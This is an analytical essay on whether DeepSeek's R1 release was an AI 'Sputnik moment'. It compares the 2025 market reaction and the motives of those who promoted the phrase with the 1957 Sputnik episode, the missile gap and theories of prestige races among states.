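# DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment": status, rivalry and restraint in AI

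## What DeepSeek released and who called it a Sputnik moment

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, released an AI model called R1 on 20 January 2025. It claimed that R1 was on a par with o1, the most advanced comparable product from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Within a week, a well-known American investor had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", technology shares had fallen sharply, and President Donald Trump had described the release as a wake-up call. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957, alarming Americans who had assumed that their country led in technology. A "Sputnik moment" has come to mean a rival's visible achievement that people take as proof that their own country has fallen behind and must mobilise.

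The Sputnik comparison can affect whether governments and companies choose restraint in AI, meaning that they delay, limit or forgo developing or releasing more capable systems. A common objection to restraint is that a rival will not wait, and this is much easier to argue after a rival's surprise success. It therefore matters whether DeepSeek had overtaken anyone, who claimed that it had, and what those people wanted.

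### The company and its technology

Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, founded DeepSeek in July 2023. In 2016, he and two former classmates from Zhejiang University had set up High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. The fund built large computing clusters for trading, and by 2021 Liang was also buying chips in bulk for an AI project. He reportedly acquired 10,000 of one advanced type before the United States restricted their sale to China. High-Flyer then paid for DeepSeek's research.

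DeepSeek makes large language models, which are programs that take in text and predict what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The predictions depend on a vast set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the program predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later ones slightly better. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers to make it usable as an assistant.

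DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in late December 2024, was trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which saves a great deal of computation. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from the American competitors OpenAI and Anthropic. It also acknowledged that V3 trailed both models on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks. These were DeepSeek's own tests, but they placed V3 close to the frontier, the highest general capability available at the time.

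Training on this scale takes a lot of processing power, or compute, which in practice means thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek ran the main stage of V3's training in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. It put the cost of the official training run at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The choice of chip reflected American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The H800 was a weakened version of the processors most American companies used, and it complied with those limits, as The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* explained in January 2025. Many observers had expected the controls to keep Chinese developers well behind.

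### From R1 to the market fall

R1 is a reasoning model. Unlike an ordinary language model, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it check its work and change course. OpenAI had introduced the approach commercially with o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek put a preview of its own version online on 20 November, two months before the full release.

DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3 using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In the first experiment, R1-Zero, the rewards came from simple rules. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, a program checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether code ran correctly, and whether the response kept to the required format. R1-Zero learned to reason well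 without being given worked examples of reasoning, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

DeepSeek's researchers fixed this in stages, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They first gave the model a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning again, also rewarding consistent language. Next they had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and trained on these along with material on other tasks, such as writing. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model helpful and harmless as well as accurate.

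DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, meaning that it published the trained parameters so anyone with suitable hardware could run and modify the model. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and sold access to the model. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "fully open-source", a slight overstatement because it did not release the training data. The licence was still very permissive, allowing both commercial use and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into six smaller models and published those too.

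On 21 January, the second day of his new term and the day after DeepSeek released its apparently cheap R1 model, Trump announced Stargate at the White House. Stargate, a private venture led by OpenAI and others, proposed to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure for AI. DeepSeek's free chatbot app, which had been available since 10 January and now ran on R1, climbed the American download charts and by 27 January had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store.

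Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made his comparison on Sunday 26 January. His full post read, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). On Monday 27 January, investors sold shares in AI companies and their suppliers, wiping out more than $1 trillion of market value.

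Trump spoke to a dinner of House Republicans in Florida at 5:33 that afternoon. The press took one phrase from the speech, that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", but he sounds more relaxed in the official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (Trump, 2025). He did not mention Sputnik. He said that nobody really knew whether the reports of a cheaper method were true, and that if they were, he regarded them as "a positive", because American companies would copy the method and spend less. He sounded put out only when he turned to America's rank, saying it was "very unusual" to hear of somebody else coming up with something: "We always have the ideas. We're always first."

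### Who made the comparison, and what they wanted

Andreessen made the phrase famous, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had used it before him. Albergotti (2025), in *The real DeepSeek revelation*, reported that Lehane had told him "more than two weeks" before the market fall that DeepSeek's success was the AI industry's Sputnik moment. The conversation therefore took place no later than about 13 January, a week before the release of R1, the model now associated with the comparison. Lehane must have had V3 and DeepSeek's earlier work in mind.

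The evidence for this is a little thin. Albergotti paraphrased most of the remark and published it on 28 January, when the Sputnik comparison was already widespread. Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*, an interview conducted before the Stargate announcement, quotes Lehane directly, and there he was more cautious: "We could be heading towards a Sputnik moment for AI, too". His reason was that China was working hard to improve its models, and he did not name DeepSeek. The two accounts together make it very likely that Lehane was using the comparison by mid-January, but only Albergotti reports that he had already applied it to DeepSeek without qualification.

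Lehane's interest in the comparison can be traced to proposals his company had published on 13 January. In its "Economic Blueprint", OpenAI (2025) asked American governments for heavy public support for energy and computing infrastructure, including commitments to buy what new facilities produced and measures to make lending to them safer. The company argued that investment funds around the world were waiting to back AI projects, and that the money would go to projects backed by China if the United States did not attract it. In the Brunswick interview, Lehane put the sum at about $175 billion and described the contest for it as zero-sum. OpenAI stood to gain directly from such a programme because it needed a great deal of computing capacity.

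OpenAI lacked public enthusiasm. In *OpenAI outlines how the US could lead the global AI race*, published the day the Blueprint appeared, Albergotti (2025) noted that a fair share of Americans thought AI development was a bad idea. He wrote that OpenAI would struggle to persuade most of the country that this was "the new space race" and that taxpayers should support it. An event like Sputnik would make that argument more persuasive.

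Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company could build a model like R1 with few and inferior chips, American companies might be overspending on infrastructure. Lehane thought the country should spend more. In *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition*, an opinion article published after the market fell, he dismissed "short-sighted market narratives", compared Stargate to American arms production in the Second World War, and warned that failing to speed up construction would hand the future to the Chinese Communist Party. On 30 January, when OpenAI announced that it would supply models to the US National Laboratories, GBH (2025) broadcast an interview with him about Stargate, DeepSeek and the new government work. None of this shows that he was insincere, but OpenAI's requests predate the alarm over R1, and DeepSeek served as an argument for a programme the company already wanted.

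Andreessen's interest is harder to identify, since he asked for nothing in his post. His firm invests in technology start-ups, and R1 affected such investors in conflicting ways. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning with DeepSeek*, described how venture capitalists had put huge sums into companies developing large language models. A free model of similar quality threatened the value of those stakes, but start-ups that build products on other people's models could expect lower costs.

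His position on policy was clearer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025) counted him among those who wanted the government to support American AI companies and loosen regulation, and it cited Lina Khan, until recently the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as a sceptic of such calls. His firm also took up the phrase. In *DeepSeek*, a discussion published on 6 February, Sinofsky and Casado (2025) asked how founders, researchers and policymakers should act if this really was a Sputnik moment.

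### What the phrase claims

By early February the comparison had spread well beyond the people who started it. The columnist Fareed Zakaria thought it was too weak. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, he called the episode in some ways a bigger deal than the original, since few people in 1957 had believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. Two research institutes rejected the comparison. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* denied that the release was a turning point in the competition, and CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* described it instead as a new chapter. The disagreement arises partly because the phrase combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

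One claim is that China had overtaken the United States. The Diplomat concluded that China "might be in the lead". DeepSeek itself claimed only to have matched o1, a model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. In the same interview in which Lehane raised the prospect of a Sputnik moment, he estimated that the United States was between six months and three years ahead.

The events of that week show that investors were shocked, but they are much weaker evidence that the wider public was. Installing a free chatbot out of curiosity is little sign of dread. Specialists had less reason to be surprised because, according to Albergotti, they had followed DeepSeek with admiration for most of a year. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, Malik (2025) argued that the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. Zakaria embraced the analogy, but he also thought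 the blow was to American self-regard, and he now saw the assumption of a safe lead as hubris.

The remaining claim, that the government had to mobilise, is a recommendation and does not follow automatically from the other two. Trump's first response was that cheaper methods would save American companies money, and Albergotti expected the release to change "probably nothing", except perhaps to bring tighter restrictions on chips. The timing also complicates the claim, because Trump had presented Stargate six days before the market fell and had already revoked his predecessor's rules on AI when he mentioned DeepSeek in Florida.

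## What happened in 1957 and what the comparison claims

Sputnik was an aluminium alloy sphere, 23 inches across and weighing 184 pounds, with a simple radio transmitter inside. It carried no scientific instruments, and its battery died after three weeks. Soviet engineers had planned a more sophisticated satellite, but they built this one in a month to launch before the Americans did, as Barnhart recounts in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (2022). According to NASA, the satellite had passed over the United States twice without anyone noticing by the time Radio Moscow announced the launch.

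The Americans could probably have launched first. In 1954 Wernher von Braun, a German-born engineer who built rockets for the US Army, asked for $100,000 to start a satellite programme, and the government refused. Two years later his team fired a four-stage rocket whose last stage might have reached orbit. But the Defense Department had given the satellite job to the Navy, so the Army filled the nose cone with sand, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*.

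President Dwight Eisenhower preferred the Navy's Vanguard programme, partly because it used a research rocket and looked less military. The CIA was secretly developing reconnaissance satellites, and he hoped that a scientific satellite would first establish a right to pass over other countries.

### What Eisenhower's officials knew

The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, six days after the launch, record a fairly calm discussion. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said that the launch "had not come as a surprise", because analysts had expected the Soviet Union to be capable of it from about November. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, saw a benefit in the fact that Sputnik had crossed almost every country on earth and nobody had protested. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, was gloomier, calling the first foreign reactions "pretty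 somber" and expecting the American position on disarmament to become harder to defend.

Officials thought Sputnik had not changed the military balance, for two reasons. First, they already knew the Soviet Union could build very large rockets, because in August it had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Sputnik did not show that such a missile could hit its target. Second, and more importantly, the United States had hundreds of bombers that could destroy the Soviet Union regardless of what was in orbit. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of a cabinet meeting, Quarles warned against judging the two countries' relative strength by the satellite alone.

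On 9 October 1957, Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions about security, "not one iota". He described it as "one small ball in the air" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*).

Later accounts sometimes credit Eisenhower with knowing more than he did. American Heritage says he was reassured by photographs from the secret U-2 spy plane, which showed that the Soviet Union trailed in ICBMs. But at the same news conference he conceded that Soviet rockets had "a very powerful thrust", and Quarles told the Council that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had believed. In January 1958 Eisenhower told Congress that the country was "probably somewhat behind" in some areas of long-range missile development (Eisenhower Library, *1958 State of the Union*, 1958), so his confidence is easier to explain as confidence in American bombers.

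### The alarm in the press and Congress

Newspapers quickly drew the inference that Quarles warned against. Tom Wilkinson writes in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* that the Chicago Daily Tribune and the Los Angeles Times took the satellite as evidence of a Soviet ICBM. Senator Richard Russell said that the Russians had "the ultimate weapons", and the editor of the magazine Aviation Week demanded a congressional investigation. Life published "The Case for Being Panicky". The Soviet Union did have a rocket powerful enough for an ICBM, but a successful test did not mean it had a force of armed missiles ready to fire.

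Democrats stood to gain from the alarm, since Eisenhower was a Republican and an election was due in 1960. An aide to Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, advised that the issue, properly handled, would "blast the Republicans out of the water". Johnson held widely publicised hearings on American preparedness, though Time pointed out that he had been calling for economy only that summer. Senator Stuart Symington, another Democrat with presidential hopes, demanded immediate steps to catch up. The Harvard Crimson's *Ike, Scientists Plan Discussions On Missiles, Satellite Progress* (1957) reported, however, that he acknowledged the Soviet Union had no operational ICBM.

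The wider public was less frightened than the headlines suggest. In a Gallup poll taken between 11 and 14 October, only half of respondents were surprised that the Soviet Union had launched first, and 61 per cent thought satellites would probably serve good purposes. Samuel Lubell, a political analyst, found no evidence of panic. Barnhart concludes that the hysteria was largely confined to the elite.

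Still, Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought it could wipe out most American cities within hours. Months of alarming coverage may have shaped these beliefs as much as the satellite itself did.

### What the government did

The first official response was restrained. The administration ordered an urgent review of the missile programme but planned no "dollars-be-damned" crash effort, according to Time's *The Race to Come*. At the Council meeting, Arthur Larson, an aide to Eisenhower, suggested aiming for the next great breakthrough, perhaps a manned satellite or a trip to the moon, though he first said he was not sure he believed it himself. Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field of research, and he told everyone present to stand by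 the existing satellite plan.

Eisenhower had already begun to hedge two days before that meeting, when, according to NASA, he asked his outgoing defence secretary to have the Army prepare a rocket for a satellite. The order took a month to reach von Braun's base. By then the Soviet Union had launched a second Sputnik, carrying a dog. On 6 December the Navy's Vanguard rocket rose four feet in front of the television cameras and exploded. The Army put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958.

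Eisenhower also asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for defence, to speed up existing missile programmes. He admitted that two-thirds of it, nearly $900 million, was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need for acceleration", in words Barnhart takes from the historian Walter McDougall. The whole request was still modest, at less than 2 per cent of the $72.8 billion he expected the federal government to spend that fiscal year. His next budget added another $1 billion for missiles, bringing the total to $5.3 billion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *New Budget Totals $73.9 Billion; Includes Education Aid Program*. To pay for the military increase, he cut money for hospitals and urban development.

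The more lasting changes were civilian. In July 1958 Congress authorised NASA, the civilian space agency. Eisenhower had at first wanted the Defense Department to run the space programme because he expected it to resist expensive spectacles. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, a seven-year, $1 billion programme of loans and grants to improve the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. ProQuest, in its summary of that Congress, calls the act the largest commitment to education the federal government had ever made.

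The Apollo programme, which landed people on the moon, had other causes besides Sputnik. President John F. Kennedy proposed it on 25 May 1961, three and a half years after Sputnik. The Soviet Union had put the first person into space six weeks earlier, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had just failed. Spending peaked at over 4 per cent of the federal budget. Barnhart gives that figure for Apollo in one place and for space and technology as a whole in another. The broader reading is safer, since Apollo was only part of the space budget.

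### The missile gap

Sputnik also helped create the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more ICBMs than the United States. The belief lasted four years. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have a three-to-one advantage.

American intelligence agencies issued their most important forecast in February 1960. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), compares the forecast's figures with the number of launchers that analysts later established the Soviet Union had deployed.

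| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecasters had very little evidence. In early 1960, they had not identified a single Soviet launch site. They could observe tests, and they assumed that the Soviet Union meant to deploy in quantity any missile it kept testing. They based their low estimate on what one factory could produce and their high estimate on what two could. In fact, Soviet leaders had decided to field only a handful of their first ICBM, which was powerful but cumbersome, while they developed a smaller replacement.

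There were signs that estimates of the Soviet missile force were too high. An expert panel had expected 30 to 40 test launches by the summer of 1959, but the Soviet Union had made only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, but still thought it might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Soviet boasting made the high numbers easier to believe. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, but a CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact.

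Politics made the error harder to correct. In January 1960 a new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap. He explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Johnson opened a Senate hearing a week later by asking why the administration had changed the "yardstick". Dulles insisted that he had more evidence as well as a different method, but the senators were sceptical and thought the improved estimate looked convenient for the administration.

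The Air Force's intelligence chief argued that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, not just a force large enough to deter attack. Eisenhower could not publish the U-2 photographs without admitting that the flights had violated Soviet airspace. The photographs would not have settled the matter anyway, because they covered only part of the country. The columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop continued to argue that missiles might be hidden in the rest.

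Kennedy campaigned on American decline in 1960, and talk of a missile gap helped him win. In the summer of 1961, satellite photographs began to fill gaps in what the government knew about Soviet missile sites. As late as that September, estimates within the government ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a revised estimate from later that month that the office has also published, reduced the number to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still estimated about 50. Even the revised figure was well above the four launchers in the later count.

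In the same estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of Europe. Soviet missile power was therefore real, but Americans had misjudged which countries it could reach.

### Three meanings of the phrase

The phrase "Sputnik moment" makes three claims: that a country has lost its lead, that the public is shocked, and that the country needs to mobilise. These fit the events of 1957 unevenly. The Soviet Union led in launching satellites and in rocket thrust, but not in scientific instruments or in the power to fight a nuclear war. Politicians and journalists were shocked, while much of the public was worried but did not panic. Sputnik was a very effective argument for spending, and some of those who used it, such as von Braun, had wanted the money for years.

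Roger Launius, a historian of spaceflight, defines a Sputnik moment as a trigger that "makes people collectively say that they need to do something". His definition, quoted in the Ploughshares Monitor's *The Sputnik moment re-examined* (2021), requires a reaction and a change of course but not the loss of the lead. Huw Roberts, writing for RUSI, requires that a rival surpass American capabilities. DeepSeek could easily meet one definition but not the other.

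The Ploughshares article concerned an earlier use of the phrase. In August 2021 China tested a vehicle that entered orbit and released a hypersonic glider, a manoeuvrable craft that is hard to intercept. An American military official called this "very close to a Sputnik moment". The American military had reportedly tracked hundreds of Chinese hypersonic tests, while the United States had made nine, most of which failed. The article argues that this lead did not change the strategic balance, because American defences could not have stopped China's existing missiles either. That point is hard to dispute, though the publication favours arms control. Officials were using the test to argue for more missile defence, so the phrase is best understood here as an argument for spending.

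The investor Kai-Fu Lee later applied the comparison to China, calling AlphaGo's matches at the board game Go the country's Sputnik moment. AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat a South Korean champion in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. The matches resemble the original more than most examples do, since a foreign rival achieved a conspicuous first in a game that China regards as its own. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a strategy of that scope takes longer than two months to prepare, so Ke Jie's defeat can at most have added urgency.

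By November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, were declaring that America's own AI Sputnik moment had arrived. Without an event that others found alarming, their declarations had little effect. In 2022 Barnhart found no American programme comparable to China's, and suggested that one reason might be the absence of a Sputnik moment.

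### The arguments over DeepSeek

DeepSeek did provide such an event. The most disputed part of the analogy was whether it also showed that the United States had lost the lead. Zakaria emphasised that DeepSeek had matched leading American models cheaply and despite years of American efforts to restrict its access to chips. He added that nobody knew exactly how much it had spent, or how far it had relied on American models for training.

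Malik replied that R1 was no technical advance on existing models. He cited tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30 per cent of the time and gave no answer 53 per cent of the time. The averages for ten leading chatbots were 40 and 22 per cent. These figures support his claim less than he suggests, because DeepSeek made fewer false claims than average. It failed mainly by not answering, which Malik attributed largely to censorship, and a test of news is weak evidence of ability in mathematics and programming, where R1 was strongest.

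Roberts had a better argument that Western companies had not lost their lead. He wrote that they had already experimented with many of DeepSeek's techniques and could now build on its published models with far more computing power. Yasir Atalan of CSIS added that DeepSeek still depended on American-designed chips, whereas the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help.

In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Alex Rampell (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz argued that the analogy understated the event. He observed that replacing a rocket that explodes takes a year, while software can spread to billions of people at once. He also expected AI to become part of almost every kind of work, and warned that whoever controlled the models could shape what people believed. These points concern how much AI matters, and would hold even if China were years behind. On the narrower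 question of how China compares with the United States, Rampell is closer to the sceptics, since he called DeepSeek a gift on the grounds that American companies could copy it.

The two sides differed mainly over what caused the shock. Malik thought the same model from an American university would have won praise without global tumult, and he attributed the panic to DeepSeek's Chinese origins. Zakaria could accept much of that, because he thought the surprise was who had built the model and under what restrictions.

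The analogy did little to determine what policies writers recommended. Rampell wanted light regulation and open models, and he welcomed Trump's repeal of his predecessor's orders on AI. Sputnik had led to a new federal agency and the largest federal education programme up to that time, so it is an odd precedent for asking the government to do less. Atalan rejected the label but still used the comparison to argue for investment. He recommended more AI infrastructure, support for open-source development and a redesign of export controls, warning that otherwise the next Chinese breakthrough might be a Sputnik moment.

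Roberts said he would be persuaded if Chinese companies integrated cheap models into the economy so effectively that China pulled ahead in productivity, or if they succeeded with a different approach, such as AI inspired by the brain, while American companies concentrated on making existing models larger. The first would be a serious loss of the lead, but by his own account Americans would realise it slowly, so it would hardly be a "moment".

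Sputnik came from a state rocket programme, whereas DeepSeek is a private company. Zakaria took this as a reason for greater concern, because it suggested strength across the Chinese economy and not just in one favoured project. But Roberts described DeepSeek's pursuit of the most advanced general AI as an exception among Chinese companies, most of which were concentrating on commercial uses. If DeepSeek is unusual in this way, it is limited evidence about the Chinese economy as a whole.

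DeepSeek also did not achieve a first comparable to putting an object into orbit, because OpenAI's o1 had come before R1. R1's low reported cost and DeepSeek's decision to publish a model of that quality were new, and Malik and Zakaria largely agreed on this.

Perhaps the most important difference is that R1's weights were public, so outsiders could test what the model could do. Soviet secrecy let the belief in a missile gap last for years, because outsiders could not inspect the missiles or even find them. DeepSeek's accounts and stock of chips remained private, however, so outsiders could much more easily be wrong about how little the model had cost to build and how well the export controls were working.

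## Why states react to a rival's success: security, prestige and relative gains

Eisenhower thought Sputnik left the United States as safe as before, yet he hurried a satellite into orbit and set up a civilian space agency. Fear of attack alone cannot explain his response, and political scientists have proposed several other motives. The motive matters for restraint, because an assurance that calms a government afraid of attack may do nothing for one afraid of looking second-best.

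### Four motives

A government motivated by security asks what a rival's new capability could do to it, then looks for a defence or weapon that would cancel the advantage. It doesn't need anyone else to know that it has found one.

Prestige depends on beliefs about other people's beliefs. In Barnhart's definition, a state has prestige if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. A state can therefore have prestige for a quality it lacks, and it gains none from an achievement it keeps secret.

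Status is a state's recognised rank among the states it compares itself with. Governments sometimes seek it even in matters that reveal nothing about a state's qualities. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon recounts that at the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman, Churchill and Stalin could not agree on who should enter the room first, so they entered at the same time through separate doors.

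A government concerned with relative gains compares its own gains with its rival's. It may turn down a beneficial agreement because its rival would benefit more.

| Motive | Reaction to expect | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A quick move to repair a specific military weakness, openly or in secret | Parity, if parity is enough to deter attack |
| Prestige | A conspicuous achievement that the public can understand | A widely shared belief that the country leads again |
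| Status | Demands for recognition, or a contest that could change the ranking | Treatment that matches the rank the government thinks it deserves |
| Relative gains | Refusal of deals that favour the rival, and efforts to hold it back | A smaller gap, even if both sides end up poorer |

### Prestige races

In an ordinary arms race, each state bases its weapons programmes on what an adversary has built or seems likely to build. Barnhart thinks scholars have mistakenly treated this as the only kind of arms race. In a prestige race, governments also respond to each other's investments, but they aim to change what people believe about who leads.

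To bring prestige, an achievement has to be exclusive, since it earns less admiration as more countries manage it. It also has to be visible, and preferably dramatic, so that people know others have seen it too. Non-experts have to understand what it means. Anyone could understand that Soviet engineers had put an object into orbit, and people around the world could pick up its signal on a radio. The particle accelerator that Stanford was building in the early 1960s was much harder to appreciate. Kennedy complained to his science advisers that it was costing $125 million and supposedly made the United States number one in the world, but he could not remember what it was.

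The achievement does not have to be useful. In the fifteenth century, rulers competed to build the most powerful wide-mouthed cannon and ended up with guns too large for their armies to take with them. More recently, some states have bought a single aircraft carrier, which attracts attention but does little for their security. Barnhart takes both examples from other scholars, who had already shown that states buy things for prestige. She asks when one state's purchase makes another want to respond.

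She answers that the achievement must come from a country close in rank to the leader. A much lower-ranked country can do something remarkable without making anyone doubt who leads. Ordinary rivalry is not enough, since the United States and Iran distrust each other deeply but are too far apart in rank to compete for first place. The achievement must also be in a field on which the leader's standing rests. Technology was such a field for Americans in 1957, because the United States had been the first to test an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb and to develop a nuclear submarine.

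Closeness in rank is the hardest of these conditions to apply, because it depends on perception. Analysts in the 1950s wrongly thought the Soviet economy was growing fast enough to threaten American dominance, and their belief made the challenge look more serious. Anyone using the theory therefore needs evidence of what people believed before the event. Otherwise, they can too easily infer from the leader's alarm that the challenger must have been close.

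### Why leaders wait and then overspend

Barnhart expects a leading country to ignore this kind of challenge for as long as it can, because it already has the rank it wants and spectacular projects take money from more practical ones. A country has to respond quickly to a military threat because delay leaves it exposed, but neglecting prestige seems harmless until a rival puts the lead in doubt. By then the government believes the country's place at the top, and part of its identity, are at stake, so it spends far more than it would have needed to earlier.

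American policy before 1957 supports the first half of this account. In 1946 RAND, then a research group within the Douglas Aircraft Company, predicted that a Soviet satellite would have repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb. In 1955 the CIA expected that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "incalculable prestige". Eisenhower's advisers repeated such warnings, but he gave priority to long-range missiles and never provided enough money to ensure that the United States launched first.

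The overspending came later, beginning in 1958 when Eisenhower's government authorised Saturn, a rocket designed to be several times more powerful than any Soviet one. Saturn had no use as a missile, but Eisenhower thought a big rocket was the only thing that would have a "major psychological effect". Kennedy went much further. In 1962 he told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space", that the moon programme had wrecked the budget, and that only beating the Soviet Union could justify the cost.

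Whether this was overspending depends on what prestige is worth. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wrote in April 1961 that major achievements in space added to national prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. If prestige brings influence over other countries, the spending had a real benefit. American officials thought it did, and commissioned polls abroad to check. In 1960 more than half of the Europeans surveyed expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in science within a decade. In France, support for neutrality in the Cold War rose from 39 per cent to 57 per cent in the year after Sputnik.

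The French figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the war in Algeria brought down France's system of government that same year. Jonathan Mercer, another political scientist, argues that prestige is an illusion with little effect on international influence. Barnhart cites him but does not settle the question. Her theory can hold even if Mercer is right, because leaders may race for something that turns out to be worthless, but the race would then be a waste of money.

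A greater difficulty is that domestic politics could explain much of the same behaviour. Barnhart treats it as a factor that makes a race more likely, because opponents in a democracy can accuse the government of letting the country fall behind, though they can also attack the expense. She also considers Kennedy more sensitive to status than Eisenhower. But the largest American commitment came only after Kennedy won an election fought partly on national decline. It is hard to say how much of the spending came from the challenge to American rank and how much from his need to keep his campaign promises.

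One case cannot settle this, and Barnhart examines only the American side of it, from 1957 to 1962. She also briefly discusses the British in Africa. In 1879 Lord Salisbury, a future prime minister, thought it was in Britain's interest that "as little should happen as possible". France nearly doubled its African holdings between 1890 and 1894, and by 1895 both main British parties supported expansion. The sequence matches her theory well, but colonies also offered trade and naval bases, so the motive is less clear than it was for the moon landing.

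Her account also suggests that restraint will be difficult, because the country that achieves the first dramatic success tends to determine the field in which the leader must reply. If the leader could reply with something harmless in another field, a prestige race would not have to accelerate a dangerous technology. Eisenhower wanted to compete through American trade, industry and agriculture. Kennedy said he would have accepted a spectacular project on earth, such as taking the salt out of seawater, if it had been as dramatic as space. He also thought Congress would not pay for medical programmes or foreign aid on the same scale.

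Barnhart nevertheless hopes experts could steer a future AI race towards projects that serve the public, such as using AI on social problems that have so far seemed intractable. Such projects could win admiration without threatening anyone. In her main case, however, two presidents looked for a substitute without success.

### Costly symbols

Musgrave and Nexon offer a broader explanation in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*. They ask why powerful states pay for enormous projects that they expect to bring little military or economic return. They borrow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic capital, which covers possessions and performances that win recognition because people in a particular setting have come to value them. Colonies, for example, brought European powers recognition in the nineteenth century but later lost that value.

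Barnhart argues that whether an achievement impresses people depends largely on its own features. Musgrave and Nexon put more weight on history, because an achievement can seem essential to leadership in one period and mean little in the next. They argue that even the most powerful state usually has to compete by existing standards, because changing them is difficult and could undermine its own position.

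They test the argument by comparing the Apollo programme with the treasure fleets of Ming China, which made seven voyages to the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433. The Yongle emperor, who began the voyages, had seized the throne from his nephew and needed to show that he was the rightful ruler. His fleets persuaded or pressured as many as 48 states to acknowledge him as their superior. They also brought back giraffes, which the court identified as mythical animals said to appear during the reign of an illustrious ruler.

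Trade is a poor explanation for expeditions this large. The first carried 26,000 soldiers and officers, an expense a merchant fleet would have avoided. Defence is also a poor explanation, because the most serious military danger came from nomads to the north. Musgrave and Nexon conclude that the emperor funded the expeditions to obtain visible acts of submission that would impress people at home.

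They reach a similar conclusion about Kennedy, who wanted to impress allies and newly independent countries as well as Americans. They put Apollo's cost at $98 billion in 2008 prices, more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. At its peak, Apollo took 2.2 per cent of the federal budget. They also consider it significant that the programme ended soon after the Americans had won the race, when relations with the Soviet Union were improving.

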